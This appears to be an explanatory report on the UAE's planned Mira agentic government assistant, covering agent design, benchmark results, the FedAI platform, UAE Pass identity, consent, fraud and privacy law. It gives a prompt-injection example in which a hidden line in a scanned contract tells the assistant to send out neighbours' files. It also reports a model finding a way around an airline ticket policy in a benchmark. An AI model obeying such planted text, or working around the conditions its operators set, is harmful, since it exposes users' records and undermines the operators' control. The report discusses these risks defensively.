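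Residence permits would be a better test because they matter to far more people and one application can involve a sponsor, an employer, a clinic and an insurer. The authority could start with renewals in which nothing has changed since the last permit. At least at first, a person would still need to review cases in which the resident has changed jobs, divorced or stayed past an expiry date. To serve residents of Dubai, Mira would also need a connection to the emirate's separate residency directorate.

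Unlike in the other areas, many requests in education and health, such as a parent's question about a child's progress, don't involve an official decision. For these requests, the main redesign task is to bring records together, because a patient may have visited a federal hospital in Ajman and a private clinic in Dubai. Recognising a foreign degree does require a decision, much like issuing a work permit. Software can confirm the degree in seconds if the university is well known and the record is clear. But if the university has closed or changed its name, somebody has to investigate, and shortening the form won't speed that up.

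## Turning a request into a completed transaction

Even a simple passport renewal takes an AI agent about ten steps, and an early mistake can spoil later steps. Officials have described some of Mira's steps, and the rest can be inferred from how developers normally build such systems.

### How an agent carries out a request

Each tool that developers connect to an agent's language model has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. One tool might look up a passport file and require an identity number. To get the file, the model writes a short structured request containing the tool's name and the number. Ordinary software around the model checks the request, sends it to the passport authority's system and adds the reply to the text the model reads next.

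The surrounding software can log every call and refuse a request that breaks a rule, regardless of the model's confidence. But it can't improve the data, so if the authority's system returns an address from 2019, the model will normally treat it as current.

Developers also decide how much freedom to give the model. They can fix the order of the steps and use the model only to understand the user and explain what is happening, or they can give it a goal and a set of tools and let it plan. The UAE Government describes agentic AI in the second way, as software that decides which steps a task needs. A fixed order would be enough for passport renewal, since most renewals follow the same steps. Planning would help more with a newly arrived family that needs residence permits, identity cards and a school. Officials have not said which design Mira uses, and it could well use both.

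The table compares the usual steps with what officials have announced. It draws on bin Taliah's remarks to Saseendran, the launch report in Al Bayan and the UAE Government's general description of AI assistants.

| Step | Announced for Mira? |
|---|---|
| 1. Interpret the request | Yes |
| 2. Select the service | Yes |
| 3. Check eligibility | Partly: Mira will "process" requirements, but officials did not say how it will decide who meets them |
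| 4. Fetch records | Yes, from information that entities already hold |
| 5. Call each entity's system | Partly: officials promised coordination between entities but did not describe the connections |
| 6. Show the user what it will submit | Partly: "reviewing data" is an official step, but it could mean a check by the user or by the software |
| 7. Take confirmation | Yes |
| 8. Take payment | No, inferred |
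| 9. Submit the application | Yes, as part of completing the transaction |
| 10. Follow up | Only for government assistants in general |

The uncertainty about step 6 matters most to users. If "reviewing data" means Mira checks the form and the user only presses a button, the user has no real chance to catch a mistake.

### Illustration: one passport renewal

Salama, a fictional 34-year-old Emirati, is flying to Indonesia in five weeks, and her passport expires in four months. Indonesia requires six months' validity, so she needs a new one. She has already logged in. The government has not published Mira's design, so the systems below are those a renewal would plausibly involve.

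Salama tells Mira, "I'm going to Jakarta next month and my passport is nearly finished." At this point Mira has only the conversation to work with. "Nearly finished" could mean the passport is about to expire or run out of pages, and the mention of Jakarta might lead Mira to explain Indonesian visas instead. That mistake would be harmless, because Salama would notice and rephrase.

Mira then looks for the right entry in a catalogue of services, where renewal is probably listed with replacing a lost passport, replacing a damaged one and issuing a child's first passport. If Mira mistakenly filed the request as a lost passport replacement, the authority might cancel Salama's old passport at once, which could leave Salama without a valid one if the new passport came late.

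To check eligibility, Mira needs the authority's rules and the applicant's date of birth. Citizens aged 21 or over can get a ten-year passport, while younger citizens get a five-year one. The ten-year passport was only introduced in 2024, so a model relying on older training text might offer the applicant five years instead. A few lines of ordinary code applying the current rule would get this right every time.

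Next, Mira fetches Salama's passport file and her entry in the population register. If it searches by name, it may retrieve the file of another woman with the same name. Searching by identity number avoids that, but doesn't help if the record is out of date. Salama moved house last year, and the register still has her old address.

The renewal may also need answers from other systems, such as one that checks her photograph and one that lists court orders affecting travel. If the second system doesn't reply, Mira should wait or tell Salama about the delay. A badly built agent might treat the missing reply as "no orders found" and continue with the renewal.

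Mira now shows Salama the application, with her name, photograph, delivery address and the fee. The safest way to produce this page is to copy it from the draft that will go to the authority. If the model writes its own summary, the summary can differ from the draft. For example, Salama might mention her new address in the conversation, see it in the summary, and approve a form that still contains the old one.

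After the user confirms, a payment system charges their card. If the charge succeeds but the system's reply doesn't reach Mira, Mira might try again and the user would pay twice. Payment software normally prevents this by attaching a unique reference to each payment and ignoring a second request with the same reference.

Mira then submits the application to the authority's system, which should return an application number. The main risk is that Mira reports the renewal as complete when the system has rejected the application. Developers can prevent this by letting Mira report success only after it receives a number.

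The conversation may take two minutes, but the case stays open until the courier delivers the passport. If an official rejects the photograph two days later, Mira has to detect the change and alert Salama. A language model doesn't do this by itself because it runs only when other software gives it text, so Mira will need a system that records every open case and checks it for changes. Without one, Salama might not learn about the photograph until she asks about her passport a week before the flight.

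### A trade licence in Ajman

The closest working example in the UAE comes from Ajman, one of the smaller emirates. In July 2026 its government announced that it had renewed a trade licence using agentic AI, according to Aletihad's *Ajman becomes first government in UAE to launch headless government services* (2026). The system notifies business owners before their licences expire and directs them to an assistant in the emirate's AjmanOne app. The assistant asks the owner for approval and coordinates the renewal between departments.

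A licence may depend on a valid commercial lease, which a different department handles. If the lease needs renewing, the assistant guides the owner through that first, and the licence renewal then continues automatically. This is harder than looking up a record, because the software has to pause one procedure, start another and return to the first.

Ajman describes the service as "headless", a software term for a service with no fixed screen of its own. Other programs can call it, so the same renewal can run in an app, on a website or through a future assistant. Federal entities that built their services this way could connect them to Mira much more easily.

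The National's *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first* (2026) calls the transaction fully automated. This description is fair for a business with a valid lease, but an owner whose lease has expired still has to take part. The announcement covered a first transaction and gave no figures on how many renewals followed or how many went wrong. The transaction shows that a UAE government can connect an agent to two departments and get an official result. Mira will have to do the same across dozens of federal entities, whereas the departments in Ajman belong to one small government.

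### How small errors add up

Errors add up over the steps of a transaction. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a ten-step transaction only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904). It can therefore do well in a demonstration of any single step and still fail about one user in ten. The completion rate falls to about 60% at 95% accuracy per step and rises to about 99% at 99.9%.

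Developers can improve on this considerably without a better model, for example by giving the model fewer steps. Ordinary code could handle six of the ten steps in Salama's renewal: checking eligibility, fetching records, calling other systems, taking payment, submitting and following up. Code fails far less often than the model on routine operations.

Another is validation, which means checking a result against fixed rules before using it. A program can reject an expiry date that falls before the issue date, or an identity number with a missing digit. It can then tell the model what was wrong and let it try again.

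The table shows how much these methods could help. Its inputs are illustrative assumptions: a 99% success rate for each step done by the model, 99.99% for each step done by code, and checks that catch 80% of the model's errors and allow one retry.

| Design | All ten steps correct |
|---|---|
| Model does everything | 90.4% |
| Code does six steps, model does four | 96.0% |
| Model does everything, with checks and a retry | 97.9% |
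| Code does six steps, model does four with checks and a retry | 99.1% |

In a million transactions, the last design would cut failures from about 96,000 to about 9,000. Most of the work behind that improvement is conventional programming, which entities have to do separately for each service.

Retries work best for temporary faults, such as a system that takes too long to reply. They do little to fix errors that look valid. Salama's old address is a real address, so it passes every format check, and fetching it again returns the same result. A model that misinterprets a sentence once is likely to do so again. The assumption that checks catch 80% of errors is therefore optimistic for the first two steps, where Mira interprets the request and picks the service.

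Failures at different steps also tend to occur in the same transactions, as failures in different form fields do, so the simple calculation overstates how many transactions fail. This means that failures are concentrated among particular groups, such as people who have recently moved or whose names are spelled two ways in the register.

A transaction that goes through wrongly can do much more harm than one that stops. If Mira stops and passes Salama to an employee, Salama loses some time. If Mira sends Salama's passport to her old address, she may miss her flight. Good validation stops many transactions that would otherwise go through wrongly, so a carefully built Mira might complete fewer transactions by itself than a careless one.

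### How leading models do on customer-service tests

Researchers have built tests that resemble Mira's job fairly closely. The best known is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which the AI company Sierra released in 2024. A language model plays a customer with private instructions, for example to return two items from an order and exchange a third. The agent gets a written company policy and tools that read and change a mock database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final version, and the agent fails if they differ, even if it was pleasant to the customer.

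The original test covered an online shop and an airline. A 2025 version, τ²-bench, added a phone company whose customers have to do some of the work themselves, such as changing a phone setting when the agent asks. This addition is useful for judging Mira because government procedures also require people to complete some steps themselves.

In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks. In figures Anthropic published in February 2026, its Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91.9% of the shop tasks and 99.3% of the phone company tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 82.0% and 98.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3% and 98.0%. All three companies have since released stronger models, so Mira's developers could probably build on a better one, if they can use the latest models at all.

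These scores are averages over tasks and can hide inconsistency, so Sierra also measured how often an agent completes the same task on every one of several attempts. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on all eight attempts in fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks. Consistency matters more to a government than to most shops, because two citizens in the same situation are entitled to the same outcome.

A harder test from March 2026, τ-Knowledge, looks more like government work. The agent serves customers of a fictional bank, but the rules are spread over about 700 linked documents, and it has to find the relevant ones before it acts. The best models at the time completed only about a quarter of the tasks, though newer models have probably raised that score. The models tested often failed to find the right document or misapplied a complicated policy. Models had become very good at following the short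 rulebooks they were given in the shop and phone company tests, but they were much worse at working out which rules applied.

This is a reason for Mira to start with services whose rules are short, complete and current. It also makes the entities' work of writing down their requirements more important than the choice between two leading models.

The airline test also showed that an assistant can find a way around a rule. The airline's policy barred changes to the cheapest tickets, but in 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 found that it allowed customers to upgrade their cabin and then change the upgraded ticket. The model offered a customer this option, and the test counted it as a failure because its designers had not thought of it. Many customers would call that excellent service, but a residency authority might be less pleased if Mira found a similar way around one of its conditions. Officials would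 have to decide in advance whether Mira should look for such options.

The tests also leave out much of what makes government services hard. Their databases are clean, their tools nearly always work, and their simulated customers don't forge documents. Each case ends with the conversation, so the tests don't measure whether a model can follow an application for three weeks. The main versions are in English. High scores are good evidence that current models can manage the conversation and the tool calls in a routine renewal, but weak evidence that they can handle old records or a ministry whose system is down. The government could learn more by building the same kind of test around a copy of its own systems, filled with records of invented people.

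### FedAI and its gateway

An agent needs computers to run on, a model, and connections to the systems that hold people's records. The federal government wants its entities to get these from FedAI (the National Integrated Agentic AI Ecosystem). Middle East AI News' *UAE creates federal government AI* reports that the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, chaired by Sheikh Mansour, reviewed the plans in September 2026. The Cabinet approved the platform on 25 November, at the same meeting where it told entities to connect their services to Mira.

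FedAI is supposed to handle choosing suppliers, negotiating contracts and running security checks once for all ministries, instead of each ministry doing so separately. Gulf News reported that the Cabinet also amended the federal government's financial policies to include a section on buying AI. Entities can share what they build, which should lower costs. For example, if the labour ministry offered its document-checking software through FedAI, the passport authority could use it to check photographs, but would also be exposed to any weakness in the software.

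Federal entities access the platform through a National AI Gateway, which the Cabinet described as a "single secure point of access". Members of the public will presumably never see it. According to Al Bayan, entities use the gateway to find approved suppliers, available solutions, examples of use and the requirements for connecting systems, which sounds largely like a catalogue.

In software, however, an "AI gateway" usually means a checkpoint through which every request to a model passes. It can record each request, limit what a program may do and switch to another model if one fails. Unlike a catalogue, such a checkpoint would let the government reconstruct what Mira did in a disputed case or block a faulty tool for all entities at once. The National AI Gateway may combine both functions, but only the catalogue has been described in any detail.

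The Cabinet approved FedAI just over three months before Mira's planned release, which is very little time to build a public assistant on a new platform. Mira's developers probably either had early access to FedAI or started building Mira on other machines and will have to move it to FedAI later.

### What "sovereign" means

Sheikh Mohammed called FedAI "sovereign", a word that technology companies use for several different things. *Building a Sovereign Agentic Workforce*, by FedAI partner Open Innovation AI, gives a strict definition in which everything from the processors and the model to the connected tools and the monitoring must operate within national borders and under national control. The company has a commercial interest in that definition because it sells such systems with the telecoms company du, but the definition is still a useful standard for judging FedAI.

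FedAI comes closest to meeting it with open models, which anyone can download and run. Al Bayan reports that the platform will host such models on sovereign infrastructure, as a safer alternative to employees using whatever tools they find online. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using the same version for as long as it likes, and the developer never sees the data.

An American company could run its closed model in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, so that passport records never left the country, and still control the model, including when to update or withdraw it. American law can also require American companies to hand over data they control abroad. Even open models mostly run on American-designed processors, which need export approval from Washington. Full sovereignty in Open Innovation AI's sense is therefore unlikely, but keeping the data in the country under the government's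 own access rules is achievable and probably matters more to users.

The Cabinet wants at least 90% of agentic AI models and systems to run within secure government infrastructure, a target that would let up to a tenth run elsewhere. An assistant that handles passports and health records seems an obvious candidate for government infrastructure, but the Cabinet did not say which systems it would exempt.

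FedAI is also easy to confuse with the UAE Sovereign AI Platform, which Open Innovation AI (2026) announced in May with the telecoms group e& and the UAE Cybersecurity Council. That platform serves defence, national security, critical infrastructure and classified government work. The companies announced it separately, and nothing links it to Mira.

### The 17 partners

Al Bayan printed the full list of FedAI's first partners on 27 November. The list below groups them by general line of business because the government did not say what most of them will supply.

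| Type of company | Partners |
|---|---|
| UAE companies working on AI, data and cloud computing | G42, Inception42, Presight, Core42, SAAL, Open Innovation AI, Arabic.AI |
| UAE telecoms and data-centre companies | e& (listed as Etisalat), du, Moro Hub |
| American cloud and software companies | Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM |
| Canadian developer of language models | Cohere |
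| Listed only by its initials | EDC |

All 17 joined FedAI. On the same day, the government announced nine partners for a different part of the programme, which will train more than 80,000 federal employees (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). Seven of the nine are also in FedAI: e&, Inception42, Presight, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and AWS. The other two, the consultancy Accenture and the Abu Dhabi company ai71, are not.

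No official has named any of the 17 as a supplier of Mira. Arabic.AI's role is the closest to a relevant one. Wamda reported that the company will contribute its Arabic-language technology to the platform. Mira will certainly need good Arabic, but so will almost every other agent that a ministry builds, so this role doesn't link Arabic.AI to Mira specifically.

CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) states that FedAI is "expected to support Mira". It gives no source for this, and it also states that the list of partners is unpublished, although Al Bayan had printed it two days earlier. The claim about Mira is still plausible.

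The list of partners doesn't narrow down the choice of model much. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on it, but large cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models. Mira could therefore use a model from a company that isn't a partner. It could also use several models, with a small one for simple questions and a larger one for complicated requests.

### The Zero Trust policy

At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a National Zero Trust Security Policy. Gulf News reported the approval but did not describe the policy's contents, so the explanation below covers zero trust in general, not the UAE's specific rules.

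Under zero trust, each system checks every request, even one from inside the government's network. It verifies who or what is making the request, on whose behalf, and whether they need that particular information. Permissions are narrow and expire quickly. Traditional network security, by contrast, checks users when they enter the network and then lets them reach most systems inside it.

Mira makes this approach more important, because an assistant with access to every federal entity would be an attractive target. If Mira had one master key to all the databases, an attacker who took control of Mira could read everyone's records. With zero trust, the passport authority would release Salama's file only if the request came from Mira, Salama had logged in and she had an open passport request. The permission might last ten minutes and cover no one else.

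Narrow permissions also limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. A scanned tenancy contract could contain a line in tiny print telling the assistant to send back the files of everyone at the same address. Language models sometimes follow such instructions, and developers cannot fully prevent this. But if Mira's permission covers only the person who uploaded the contract, the other systems will reject the request.

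Zero trust doesn't protect Salama from mistakes Mira makes within its permissions. If she approves a renewal and Mira submits the form with her old address, every check will pass, because Mira is authorized to submit that kind of application for her.

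## Identifying the user and using personal data

Salama logged in before starting her passport renewal, and every later step depended on that login. The UAE already handles logins through UAE Pass, whose manuals are much more detailed than anything the government has published about Mira.

### How UAE Pass works

UAE Pass is an app for proving who you are, signing documents and sharing official papers. Digital Dubai developed it with the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA), a federal body, and Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement. By July 2026 it had more than 12 million registered users, according to Aletihad's *World Economic Forum recognises UAE PASS as global digital government model* (2026). That is more than the UAE's population, so some accounts probably belong to visitors or people who have left. A year earlier, users were making about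 1.5 million transactions a day, according to Alzaabi's *UAE PASS evolving toward a smarter, people-first future* (2025).

To enrol in UAE Pass, a person scans their Emirates ID, the identity card that every citizen and resident must have, and enters codes sent to their phone and email. They then choose a PIN, scan their face and set a separate password for signing documents. *What is the UAE Pass?*, from ICP, the federal authority that issues the cards, lists these steps and puts the number of available services at more than 6,000. The face scan replaced a visit to a service centre and cut enrolment from 20 minutes to under five, according to the UAE Government's *The UAE Pass app*.

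Some accounts skip the face scan. The developer manual from UAE PASS describes three levels:

| Account | What UAE Pass has verified | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (SOP1) | Phone number and email | Use some services and check signed documents |
| Advanced (SOP2) | Also the Emirates ID, through the card's PIN or an older digital identity | Use all services and sign with a four-digit PIN |
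| Qualified (SOP3) | Also the person's face or fingerprint | Use all services, sign with a longer password and add official documents |

A basic account proves only that somebody controls a phone number and an email address. Mira could safely answer that person's general questions, but it should require a qualified account before opening a medical file.

To log in to a website, the user enters an identity number, phone number or email address, and a request appears in the app on their phone. Since early 2024 they have also had to confirm a number generated by the website and then scan their face, according to Biometric Update's *UAE Pass gets security enhancement, new uses as digital ID adoption soars*. The website receives a digital token, which it uses to collect details such as the user's name and nationality.

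The token lasts one hour, according to the UAE PASS *FAQ*. That is long enough for a conversation, but a passport case can stay open for weeks. Mira can't treat Monday's login as proof that Salama wants something done three weeks later, so it will need a separate record of what she has allowed.

A service can ask for another face scan before an important transaction. A successful scan shows only that some UAE Pass user confirmed the request, so UAE Pass's *Generic Implementation Guidelines* tell developers to check that this person is the one who logged in, and to stop if not. If Mira skipped this check and sent the request to the wrong phone, Salama's brother could approve her passport application with his own face.

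UAE Pass also has a "digital vault" for official documents. It uses a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes later changes easy to detect. In September, Macdonald (2026) reported in *UAE Pass digital vault gets blockchain infrastructure upgrade* that the vault was moving to new infrastructure provided by Avalanche. A blockchain can help show that nobody has altered a certificate, but it does not settle who should be able to read it.

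UAE Pass has a consent feature for sharing personal documents. If a bank wants an employee's salary certificate, for example, the employer sends a request through UAE Pass and releases the document only if the employee approves the request on their phone. UAE Pass keeps a history of these requests, and the organisations involved may not reuse the consent for another purpose, according to UAE PASS's *Scope & Limitations*. Gulf News' *New Dh80 UAE Pass feature will make lives easier for tenants, owners* describes a similar arrangement for credit scores, announced by Etihad Credit Bureau, in which a landlord pays 80 dirhams (about $22) and the tenant grants permission.

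This is a good model for Mira, with two weaknesses. Giving a reason for the request is optional, according to UAE PASS's *Send Consent Request*, and people can't judge a request well without knowing what it is for. The feature also handles only whole documents, so a service that needs to know whether someone earns more than 10,000 dirhams a month would get the full salary certificate.

UAE PASS document sharing may not apply to Mira, because the UAE PASS manual offers it only to private organisations and directs government entities to the Government Service Bus (GSB), a separate network through which they exchange data. If Mira collects records over the GSB, as seems likely for a government assistant, the published design doesn't guarantee that Salama will see a consent request each time.

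### What officials have said about Mira's login

Sheikh Mohammed promised that Mira would recognise users, but his post, which 24.ae reprinted, did not name the system that would identify them. Saseendran's account of bin Taliah's remarks doesn't mention UAE Pass either.

It would be very surprising if Mira identified users with anything other than UAE Pass. The UAE Design System's rules for government websites make UAE Pass the primary way to sign in and require entities to get approval for any other method. U-Ask already relies on it, and so does the AI version of the government's main website, according to Dubai Eye's *AI-powered UAE government portal goes live*. When the Cabinet set its target for agentic AI in April, it listed UAE Pass among the systems the programme builds on, Dubai Media Office reported.

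It is harder to infer how much of UAE Pass Mira will use. Mira could ask users to log in once and then rely on a button in the conversation, or require a face scan for every payment. The two designs would feel similar in a demonstration but offer very different protection against a thief.

### Identity, authority and approval

When a man applies for a girl's passport at a counter, the official makes three checks, and he could pass the first but fail either of the others. The first is who he is, which the official establishes from his identity card. The second is whether he may apply for this child, since he could be her father, her uncle or a neighbour. The third is whether he wants to submit this application, with this photograph and at this price.

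UAE Pass reliably identifies users, and it can also record their approval if the service asks for a signature or a face scan. However, its guidance makes each service responsible for checking whether a user may act for someone else. Each service must keep its own list of who may represent a company or a dependant. The health ministry, for example, checks whether a user's Emirates ID number is on its list of company representatives and then offers a choice between a personal and a company session.

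This works when every entity has its own website, but it will be awkward for a single assistant. An accountant might represent a company at the health ministry but have no authority at the labour ministry. Mira would have to check with each entity every time, or the government would have to build a shared register. With a shared register, the accountant could register once, but a single wrong entry, such as one for a former employee that nobody removed, could give access to the company's affairs at every ministry.

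With Mira, Salama is authorising software as well as acting for herself. Safahi (2026), in *Capability Is Not Permission*, draws on a career in payments to explain what such an authorisation needs. A bank card could pay for anything, but the bank approves a specific amount at a specific shop, and the cardholder can cancel the card everywhere at once. But people give AI agents instructions like "handle my inbox" with no limits, and the agent has to guess the rest. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, also argues that agents need permission rules before they act.

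Salama's cousin, for example, might ask Mira to "look after my family's visas", meaning that it should send reminders, but Mira might interpret this as permission to cancel the visa of a son who has moved to London. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, compare AI agents to brokers and elected officials, who act for others with incomplete information and can serve them badly without meaning to. An AI agent used by millions of people repeats this problem on a much larger scale.

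### How much to approve in advance

The government could let Mira act in three ways, and would probably combine them.

| Arrangement | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each transaction | Salama checks and confirms one passport renewal | She can catch a mistake, and there is a record of what she accepted | She stops reading, or a deadline passes while Mira waits for her |
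| Standing permission | A resident tells Mira to renew his identity card whenever it is about to expire | Nobody forgets a routine task | His situation changes, but the permission stays the same |
| Action without a request | The government starts paying an allowance when a child is born | Help reaches people who didn't know they could apply | A person may not know that the government has acted, or may not want it to |

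Officials seem keen to go beyond having users approve each transaction. Bin Taliah said Mira would process requirements "proactively", and an editorial in The National says the government aims to meet people's needs before they arise. Abu Dhabi has gone furthest. Without being asked, TAMM's AutoGov feature handles the paperwork for renewals and pays what the user owes, according to Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026). Presumably the user has to switch it on and save a card first, which would make it a standing permission. The National (2026) describes TAMM as a system in which people increasingly don't need to apply at all.

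There are good reasons for this. Many residents pay fines because they forgot a renewal date, and few of them would have wanted to think about the renewal. Asking for approval also becomes less useful the more often Mira does it. If Mira asked Salama to confirm every lookup, Salama would soon tap "yes" without reading, even when the request was important.

Permission given in advance works best for actions that are cheap, easy to reverse and almost always wanted, such as renewing an identity card. It works less well for renewing a domestic worker's permit, because the family may have decided to let the contract end or the worker may have decided to leave. A good advance permission would specify the service, set a maximum fee and expire after a year. Mira would notify the user a few days before each action so that they could stop it.

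Acting without a request suits reminders, drafts and benefits that nobody would refuse. It suits obligations such as fines less well, even though the government already knows who owes them, because charging a saved card without asking would remove the person's chance to dispute the fine first. Ajman's trade licence renewal is a sensible compromise because it waits for the owner's approval.

### Acting for a worker or a child

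Work permits are hard because they involve two people with different interests. The employee who files the application for a company logs in as himself, and the ministry's records have to show that he may represent that company. He can't give approval on the worker's behalf. If the job offer states a salary of 3,000 dirhams, the worker needs to see that figure and accept it personally, ideally on a phone the employer doesn't control.

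A worker who is still abroad has no Emirates ID. Visitors can register for UAE Pass with a passport, according to the UAE PASS guidance. Recruits might confirm an offer that way once they arrive, but by then they may have borrowed money and left another job. Mira would also have to limit what the employer sees. The company needs to know that the worker has passed the medical test but doesn't need the rest of the clinic's report.

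For children, UAE PASS suggests that a service link the parent's and child's identity numbers, then let the parent choose between acting for "self" and acting for a dependant. This covers most families but becomes difficult after a divorce, because UAE family law separates custody (daily care) from guardianship (legal and financial decisions). A mother with custody may need school reports and clinic appointments while the father remains the guardian. A link that records only "parent" would give each of them too much access or too little. The link also has to end at some point, and a 16-year-old may reasonably want to see a doctor without a parent reading about it in Mira.

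The case of a domestic worker is more troubling. Her sponsor usually handles her papers, and she may live in the sponsor's house and not read Arabic or English. Suppose the sponsor sets up UAE Pass for her on an old phone, asks her to look at the camera once and keeps the phone. If the sponsor then used Mira, it would receive a valid login from her verified account. The sponsor could not pass later face scans without her, but could tell her to look at the camera again.

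Better identity checks can't solve this, because the right person is in front of the phone. A confirmation in her own language would help, together with a way to reach an official without the sponsor knowing. The sponsor should be allowed to renew her permit but not to read her medical records or withdraw a complaint about unpaid wages. Mira should also tell her directly when the sponsor applies to cancel the permit. A government that wanted to protect such workers could do so more easily through Mira than through the present system, in which many never see the application.

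### Stolen phones and UAE Pass fraud

A thief who steals Salama's locked phone has to unlock it and get past the UAE Pass PIN or face scan. The greater danger is that a thief snatches the phone while it is unlocked. If Mira stays logged in for a month, as many shopping apps do, the thief could read her records and perhaps change her delivery address.

Tabrez explains in *Do not share your UAE Pass login details with anyone* that UAE Pass users can recover their account on a new phone and delete it from the old one, or do this at a kiosk. Mira would need to end the session, pause open requests and show Salama any permissions added since the theft. Otherwise, a standing instruction created by the thief could remain active after the new login.

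In most of the documented frauds, criminals got in by persuading the victim to approve a login, not by theft. In September 2023, officials responded to claims on social media by calling UAE Pass "completely secure", Gulf Today (2023) reported. A month later, *「UAE PASS」を悪用した詐欺への警戒* (2023), a warning from the Consulate-General of Japan in Dubai, described the method. Anyone could enter a stranger's phone number on a website and make a login request appear on that person's phone. The criminal phoned immediately, pretended to be an official carrying out security checks and asked the victim to approve the request. Once inside, the caller could read out the victim's details to seem genuine, then ask for bank information or a "test" transfer.

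Both descriptions could be accurate. The software may have worked as designed, since the victim did approve the login, but the victim may not have understood what they were approving.

The number check and face scan that UAE Pass introduced in early 2024 made it harder to approve a login by accident. But a caller can tell the victim which number to confirm and say that the scan is part of a security check. In May 2024, Digital Dubai warned that fraudsters were asking people both to approve requests and to share login codes. In September, Dubai's residency directorate described a recent surge in such scams (Gulf Today, 2024). *UAE Pass security alert* (Pavithran) describes another TDRA warning, about criminals who persuade people to replace a SIM card or complete a face verification. With a replacement SIM, the criminal receives the victim's codes.

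The scams have continued. Dubai Police arrested a gang that posed as consumer protection staff and used UAE Pass to access bank details, according to Dubai Eye's *Dubai Police arrests gang posing as officials to gain UAE PASS access*. In 2026, police warned about callers from an invented "Dubai Crisis Management" department, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Pretending to Be Officials Are Targeting Your UAE Pass*. Nayeem's *How to protect your UAE PASS from scammers* (2026), published two days after Mira's launch, lists fake "account suspended" messages and copied login pages among current tricks. None of these warnings includes the number of victims, and successful fraud may be rare compared with 1.5 million transactions a day.

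Banks have responded by dropping codes sent by text message or email. They had to finish by 31 March 2026 and now ask customers to approve payments in the bank's app, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Banks Phase Out OTPs Amid Fraud Surge*. *UAE banks drop SMS OTPs and switch to biometric verification* (Al-Minshawi, 2026) reports that some banks have suspended app access for customers who haven't completed face and iris verification. This is an inconvenience for customers who can visit a branch, but a similar rule in Mira could prevent someone from renewing a residence permit.

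Mira may also weaken the advice that helps people recognise scams. Digital Dubai says that government entities do not phone to ask for UAE Pass approval. A proactive assistant will contact people, tell them that a document is about to expire and ask them to confirm something, which is how many scams begin. The government could preserve the rule by having Mira send only plain reminders without links and accept approvals only after users open the app themselves.

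### What the law covers

The UAE's main privacy law is Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021 on the Protection of Personal Data. It gives people rights that a Mira user might want, such as the right to see and correct their data and to object to automated decisions that seriously affect them.

But Article 2 excludes "government data", "government authorities that control or process personal data", and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. On a plain reading, the law therefore does not apply to a federal ministry that runs Mira or supplies records to it. It might also not apply to a private company that hosts Mira, at least for that work, because government data is excluded no matter who handles it. The European Union's data protection law, by contrast, generally covers public authorities.

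The law has been in force since January 2022, but more than three years later even private companies had no set deadline for complying, because the deadline depended on implementing regulations that the government had not yet published.

Government records still have some protection. The cybercrime law of 2021 punishes people who break into government systems or unlawfully collect personal data, and the criminal code punishes officials who disclose secrets. These laws deter a clerk from selling Salama's file, but they don't give her a right to ask which entities Mira consulted about her.

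Health records have stricter rules, and Article 2 of the privacy law excludes health data that another law covers. Federal Law No. 2 of 2019, on information technology in health care, applies to public and private providers. It requires them to keep patient information confidential and generally forbids using it for non-health purposes without the patient's consent, with exceptions including courts, public health and inspections. It also bars them from storing or processing health data abroad unless a ministerial decision allows it, so if Mira handles appointments and test results, its language model will normally have to run inside the country. Individual emirates add further rules, such as the Dubai Health Authority's standard on access to health information systems.

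Other exchanges between entities depend heavily on policies and agreements. The *UAE API Market Place User Guide* (2022) lists data confidentiality, data usage and approvals among the responsibilities of entities that connect over the GSB. Individual institutions also write their own rules. *Data Sharing* (2025), a policy from Zayed University, a federal university, requires protection that matches the sensitivity of the data.

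Most of the changes in 2025 and 2026 made data easier to share, including the Cabinet's API and data-sharing policies. Sharjah approved a data-sharing guide for its own government in 2025. To protect data, the Cabinet approved the zero trust policy in November 2026. A child safety law that took effect in January 2026 limits how online platforms collect data from children under 13, but lawmakers wrote it mainly for commercial platforms, so it does not clearly protect a pupil's records in Mira.

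A policy can bind civil servants as firmly as a law if their superiors enforce it. But it protects people less when something goes wrong, because the Cabinet can change it at its next meeting, whereas a person can rely on a statute in court. The government could provide much of the missing protection by publishing terms of use that give Mira's users the same rights they would have against a private company.

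### The surveillance concern

Mira could combine a person's health, school, employment and immigration records. Each record is fairly limited alone, but together they show where a family lives, who employs the parents, which child is struggling at school and when each person's permit expires.

Forms record what people apply for, but conversations with Mira would also reveal what they are worried about, which no ministry has a record of today. A worker might ask how to report an employer, then decide not to. A wife might ask whether she would lose her residence permit after a divorce. If Mira stored these questions under the users' names, it would hold a record of intentions they had not shared with any official.

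Foreign nationals have the most to lose because the state can end their right to live in the country. The UAE tests applicants for residence permits for HIV and generally refuses those who test positive. A resident who wanted to ask Mira about HIV treatment would have good reason to wonder whether the residency authority could see the question. Even if it couldn't, the fear might keep the person from seeing a doctor.

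Human rights groups have long criticised the UAE for spying on dissidents. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that somebody had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, with the Pegasus spyware. Mansoor later received a ten-year prison sentence, which Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned. In 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack activists and foreign officials, and the New York Times reported that ToTok, a popular chat app, was a government spying tool. The app's makers denied it, and the telecoms regulator said that approved apps had to meet its privacy standards. In 2021 the foreign ministry called reports that the UAE had targeted journalists "categorically false".

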